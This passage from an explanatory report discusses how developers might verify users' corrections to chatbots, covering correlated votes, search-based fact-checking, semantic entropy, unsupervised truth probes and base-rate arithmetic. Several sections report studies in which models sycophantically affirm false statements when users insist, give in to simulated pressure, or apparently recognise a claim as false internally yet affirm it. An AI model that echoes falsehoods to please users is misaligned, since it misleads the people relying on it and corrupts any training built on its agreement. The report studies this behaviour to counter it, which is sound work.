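*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the three newest models were the most accurate, at about 92% each, but shared more of their remaining errors than the weaker ones did. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the three newest models was still more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%. The number of effective votes measures how independent the judges are, so a panel with more of them can be less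 accurate. Unlike Kohli's study, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that family mattered, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones.

### When many users tell a chatbot the same thing

The formula for effective votes also applies to people. Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the correlation between any two users' errors is only 0.05. They count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20 independent users. A million such users also count as about 20. A developer who treats each user as an independent vote will therefore greatly overestimate the evidence for a popular claim, even if every user is sincere.

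One lesson from Community Notes is to judge a correction by who agrees with it instead of how many people do. It deserves more weight if those users normally disagree with each other than if they always vote alike. This is hard to apply to chatbots, because a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can become public, and normally only one person reads a given chatbot reply. A developer would first have to recognise that thousands of differently worded chats concern the same claim, and then know enough about each user to tell who usually disagrees with whom.

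Peer prediction and the surprisingly popular rule need people to predict what others will say, which users seldom do in ordinary chats. Occasionally a user does this without being asked, for example by writing that most people think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia but it's really Harrisburg. A user who anticipates the common mistake is more likely to have looked up the answer. But people with false beliefs also point out that most others disagree with them, as people who believe the Earth is flat often do.

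## Checking a user's claim against sources and against the model

When only one user has made a claim, the developer can't check it against what other users say, and has to look it up or test how consistently the model gives a different answer.

### One message, four kinds of claim

Suppose an assistant has planned a family's trip to a castle next Tuesday, by car, with lunch in the castle restaurant. The user replies, "No, the castle is closed on Tuesdays. My father uses a wheelchair, we'd rather eat outdoors, and the bridge into town shut this morning."

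| Part of the message | Kind of claim | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The castle is closed on Tuesdays | public fact | the castle's website, a search engine, perhaps the model's own knowledge |
| The father uses a wheelchair | private fact | only what the user has written before |
| The family would rather eat outdoors | preference | nothing, because the user decides |
| The bridge shut this morning | new event | traffic reports and local news, once somebody has published them |

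The assistant can accept what the user says about the wheelchair and the picnic. A mistake there would affect only this family, and neither statement belongs in the weights of a model that serves other people. The castle's opening days matter to everyone who asks about it, so a developer might want to train on that claim and has good reason to check it first. The claim about the bridge also matters to everyone, but the model was trained before this morning, so a conflict between the claim and what the model learned is no evidence that the user is wrong.

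A user who writes "I believe the castle is closed on Tuesdays" is also stating a private fact, that they believe it, which is true even if the castle is open. Euronews (2025) reports on research in which chatbots were more likely to correct a false belief than to acknowledge that the user held it. The models also treated words such as "know" and "believe" as signs that a statement was accurate.

### Looking the claim up

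The usual procedure comes from two tools for checking text that a model has written. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into short claims and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from Wei, Yang and colleagues in 2024, has a language model write Google queries for each claim and judge the results. The same steps work on a user's message:

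1. Split the message into single claims that make sense alone. "The castle" becomes the castle's name.
2. Search for each claim, and search again if the results don't settle it.
3. Compare the claim with what the search found. If the website gives "closed Mondays and Tuesdays from November to March", the user is right about a visit in January and wrong about one in July, so the program also needs the date.
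4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

In medicine, a knowledge graph can replace the search, as in the study of planted vaccine misinformation.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with paid annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. The 72% agreement rate therefore understates SAFE's accuracy, because the annotators made many of the mistakes.

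*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) suggests how well the last two steps work when the search is perfect. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. With the whole argument still in the context, supplying correct evidence from the benchmark raised their accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, which still left about one answer in 14 wrong. The share of answers that followed the user's error fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. These were older models with at most 14 billion parameters, so current systems may well do better.

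### When the sources are wrong or silent

A real search is much less reliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. All the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per chatbot, so Claude's 10% may be three answers. The results are also more than a year old.

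Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots had gained web search since the previous year's test and no longer declined any of the questions. Search improved some answers, but NewsGuard found the chatbots more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. They drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that imitate them. Comparing a claim with its source can't correct this kind of error, because the claim does match the page.

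Sometimes no good source exists yet. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window as a real photograph from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. In some cases, chatbots gave the right answer days later because someone had since investigated the claim and published the result. They often cited Full Fact's own articles.

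If a user says a bridge closed this morning, the correct verdict may be "undecided", because sources may not have reported it yet. An assistant has to reply at once, but it can tell the user that it found no confirmation. A developer who trains on chats in batches can repeat the search weeks later to see whether the local paper has covered the closure.

Without a search, a model can check a claim only against what it learned in training. The research that Euronews describes found that newer models told true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of about 91%, compared with about 72% for some older ones. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT judged more than 700 research claims, which are harder material, and was right about 80% of the time. Guessing would get half of them right, so the researchers corrected for chance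 as kappa does, which gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 60%. They also asked ChatGPT each question ten times in identical words, and for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

Such wavering is useful, because it shows that the model has no firm answer to set against the user's. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure it by meaning instead of wording. Their program asks the same question several times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

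SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum covers all the groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is just the share of answers in the group.

Suppose the program asks ten times when the castle is closed.

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "On Mondays" | 4 | Monday |
| "It closes every Monday" | 2 | Monday |
| "Tuesdays" | 3 | Tuesday |
| "It never closes" | 1 | never |

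The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. Treating the two wordings for Monday as different answers would give 1.28 and exaggerate the model's uncertainty. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all have different meanings. At 0.90, the model's answers are weak evidence against the user's claim, so the program should search.

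Low entropy is harder to interpret. If thousands of old travel pages list Monday as the castle's closing day, the model may answer "Monday" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero, even though the castle has since changed its hours and the user is right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to detecting what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, like DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday.

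Persistent errors are common enough to matter. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia items on which the small model Qwen2.5-7B was wrong and stayed wrong when asked again. By the tenth turn, further asking had put only three of them right. A new chat with nothing but the question put none right. (An answer can stay wrong while changing from one error to another, which semantic entropy would detect, but it wouldn't detect the same error ten times.)

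When invited to abstain if it wasn't confident, the model abstained on 94% of the items it persistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right, so this didn't separate the errors well either. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. When the answer came as a retrieved note, only 4 of 114 right answers became wrong. For errors of this kind, a developer needs information from outside the model.

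### A direction inside the network

The variation in a model's answers may also be a poor guide to the information in its network. In RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the researcher Munmun De Choudhury says that models can internally recognise a claim as false yet affirm it when a user persists. If so, a check could examine the network directly instead of the answers.

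Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this without an answer key, called contrast-consistent search. While a network processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method turns each question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and one with "No" (x⁻). It then looks for a direction in that space along which the two texts get opposite values. A small classifier, called a probe, converts the position along that direction into a probability p. Training the probe lowers

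L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

averaged over all the pairs. The squared difference is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe that gives everything a probability of 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
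| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the training doesn't establish which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, researchers usually choose the end that gives an accuracy above 50%, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the end without labels, based on statements joined by "and". On average, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly.

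Four points is a modest gain, and a deeper problem is that the loss can't distinguish truth from the many other properties that reverse when a statement is negated. A user who believes that the castle is closed on Tuesdays also rejects the claim that it is open then, so a probe that detects what the user believes can reach as low a loss as one that detects what is true. Such a probe would mislead anyone who used it to check the user's claim. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the general point that any yes-or-no property should satisfy the consistency condition.

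One such property is whether the text contains "Yes" or "No". The method removes it before training by averaging the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, then subtracting each average from its own group. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent property left after this step may not be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that the consistency term contributes little, and that much of the method's performance comes from the paired texts together with standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data.

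### Labels that predict each other

Negation links only two statements at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the links among a whole collection of claims. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the rest and none contradict each other. A set of labels gets the score

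α · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, and α sets the weight of the two parts. If a model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other 99, the sum is −10.5. If it gives each only 0.6, the sum is −51.1, so the method prefers the first set of labels.

Trying every possible set would take far too long. In the version for large collections, the pretrained model labels all the claims, and a program resolves any contradictions. The program then splits the collection into parts, trains the model on all but one, relabels the part it left out, and again removes contradictions. Claims that constrain each other, such as "closed on Tuesdays" and "open every day", stay in the same part. After relabelling every part, the program merges the new labels and starts another round. Confident learning uses out-of-sample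 predictions in much the same way, but it deletes doubtful photographs instead of changing their labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have matched training on true labels, and tries to explain why. Many sets of labels can fit the same claims, and the method picks the set that is most probable under the pretrained model, which is also the set with the shortest description under that model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide because it has learned from the largest sample of text. It calls the process semi-supervised because the guidance comes from pretraining. The reasoning resembles Krestnikov's compression hypothesis, which Krestnikov's own experiments with small models did not confirm.

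The method relies on earlier training, which limits what it can find. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who happens to like poems about the sun. Nothing in the pretrained model points to that taste, so without labelled examples the method does no better than chance. For the same reason, it cannot find the family's wish to eat outdoors.

False claims that support each other are a greater danger. For example, a user might claim that summer is warm because the Earth is then closest to the Sun, that the Earth is closest in July, and that Australia has summer in July. All three claims are false, but labelling them all "true" creates no contradiction. The method can reject them only if the model has also learned enough about Australian winters. When the training text seldom contradicts a misconception, the model lacks the knowledge to reject it this way.

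### A false statement repeated fifty times

A user who insists can also change the result of a check made in the same chat. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of insistence in *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "All spiders are venomous to humans", and sent each one to seven models 50 times in a row in a single conversation. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a response decided whether it affirmed the falsehood (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). The researchers then showed each model its own false responses in a new chat to see whether it would correct them. *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* (Digital Trends) gives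 some of the figures for individual models.

| Model | Responses that affirmed the falsehood | Errors corrected in a new chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | under 1% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08% | none of 4 |

GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the 50th repetition. Financial Express reports that the model alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement in 34 of its 100 conversations. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, which fits the idea that a model is less likely to affirm a falsehood when it has learned more about the subject.

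In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models in 33 increasingly forceful messages that ended in insults. Most models resisted the pressure fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%. Part of the increase may come from labelling errors, because DeepSeek often replied with sarcasm that the annotators found hard to classify.

The newest of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. Even in this group, the newer models did far better than GPT-3.5.

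New chats worked much better in the Arizona study than in *Not One Belief*, where they fixed nothing, probably because the errors had different causes. Most of the false responses in the Arizona study came from the conversation, which a new chat removes. The trivia errors in *Not One Belief* came from the weights, which stay the same in every chat.

Newer models can still give in quickly if they are small. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first made sure that a model could answer a question correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted it, asserted a false answer, insisted, and finally appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters adopted the false answer to 300 of 313 questions. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell with size, from 89.7% at 2 billion parameters to 55.4% at 9 billion.

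The models did not always stick with the wrong answer after giving in. When Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same chat, Llama was right on only 8% of the questions where it had given in, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was right on 93%. In a new chat, both were right on about 90% or more. The wording of these questions differed slightly, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's failures, using the same final question each time. Llama was right 16 times with the full conversation in its context and 42 times with a neutral conversation instead. If a chat log shows a model agreeing with a user's correction, a developer therefore can't take that as a sign that the correction was true, or even that the model would give the same answer a moment later.

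Asking the model to disregard the user's argument rarely works. Shnaidman's experiments tested three interventions: having the user withdraw the false claim, telling the model to ignore it, and making the model verify its own answer. Each restored the original behaviour in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and test. A neutral summary of the conversation worked in 11, and deleting the conversation worked in all 14. Deletion could be expected to work, because it leaves almost the same prompt as in a chat without any pressure. A program should therefore check the claim about the castle in a separate context, without the user's arguments.

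The program should also leave out the user's opinion. Yao and colleagues found that an opinion sways models even when the user gives no argument for it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to sound warm made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when a question included the user's wrong answer. The program should therefore ask "On which days is the castle closed?" rather than "The user says the castle is closed on Tuesdays. Is that right?"

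### How many accepted claims are false

Even an accurate check can accept many false claims if most of the claims it receives are false. Suppose 1,000 users contradict the model, 20% of them are right, and a check gives the correct verdict on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It would accept 180 true claims and 80 false ones, so about 31% of the claims it accepted would be false.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
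|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| False claims | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The check accepts 260 claims, and 80 of them, or 31%, are false. In general, if a share b of the claims are true and the check is right with probability a, the share of accepted claims that are false is

(1 − b)(1 − a) / [(1 − b)(1 − a) + b·a]

| Accuracy of the check | 50% of claims true | 20% true | 5% true |
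|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 16% |

At 80%, ChatGPT's accuracy on the research claims, half of the accepted corrections would be false if 20% were true to begin with.

The share of users' corrections that are true tends to fall as models improve. Suppose users contradict half of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, users will make 100 true corrections and 40 false ones per 1,000 answers, so 71% of corrections are true. If it is right 98% of the time, they will make 10 true corrections and 49 false ones, so only 17% are true. A developer who keeps the same check as the model improves will therefore train on a growing share of false corrections.

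Asking for more evidence before accepting a claim lowers the share of accepted claims that are false, but it also rejects some true corrections. This is often worthwhile, because missing a true correction leaves the model unchanged, while accepting a false one makes it worse. Suppose the developer adds a second check that is also right 90% of the time, and accepts only claims that pass both. The second check could be a search of different sources, or agreement among users who normally disagree. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 162 true claims and 8 false ones pass, and the false share drops from 31% to about 5%. If they make all the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same outdated page, all 80 false claims pass again and the share stays at 31%.
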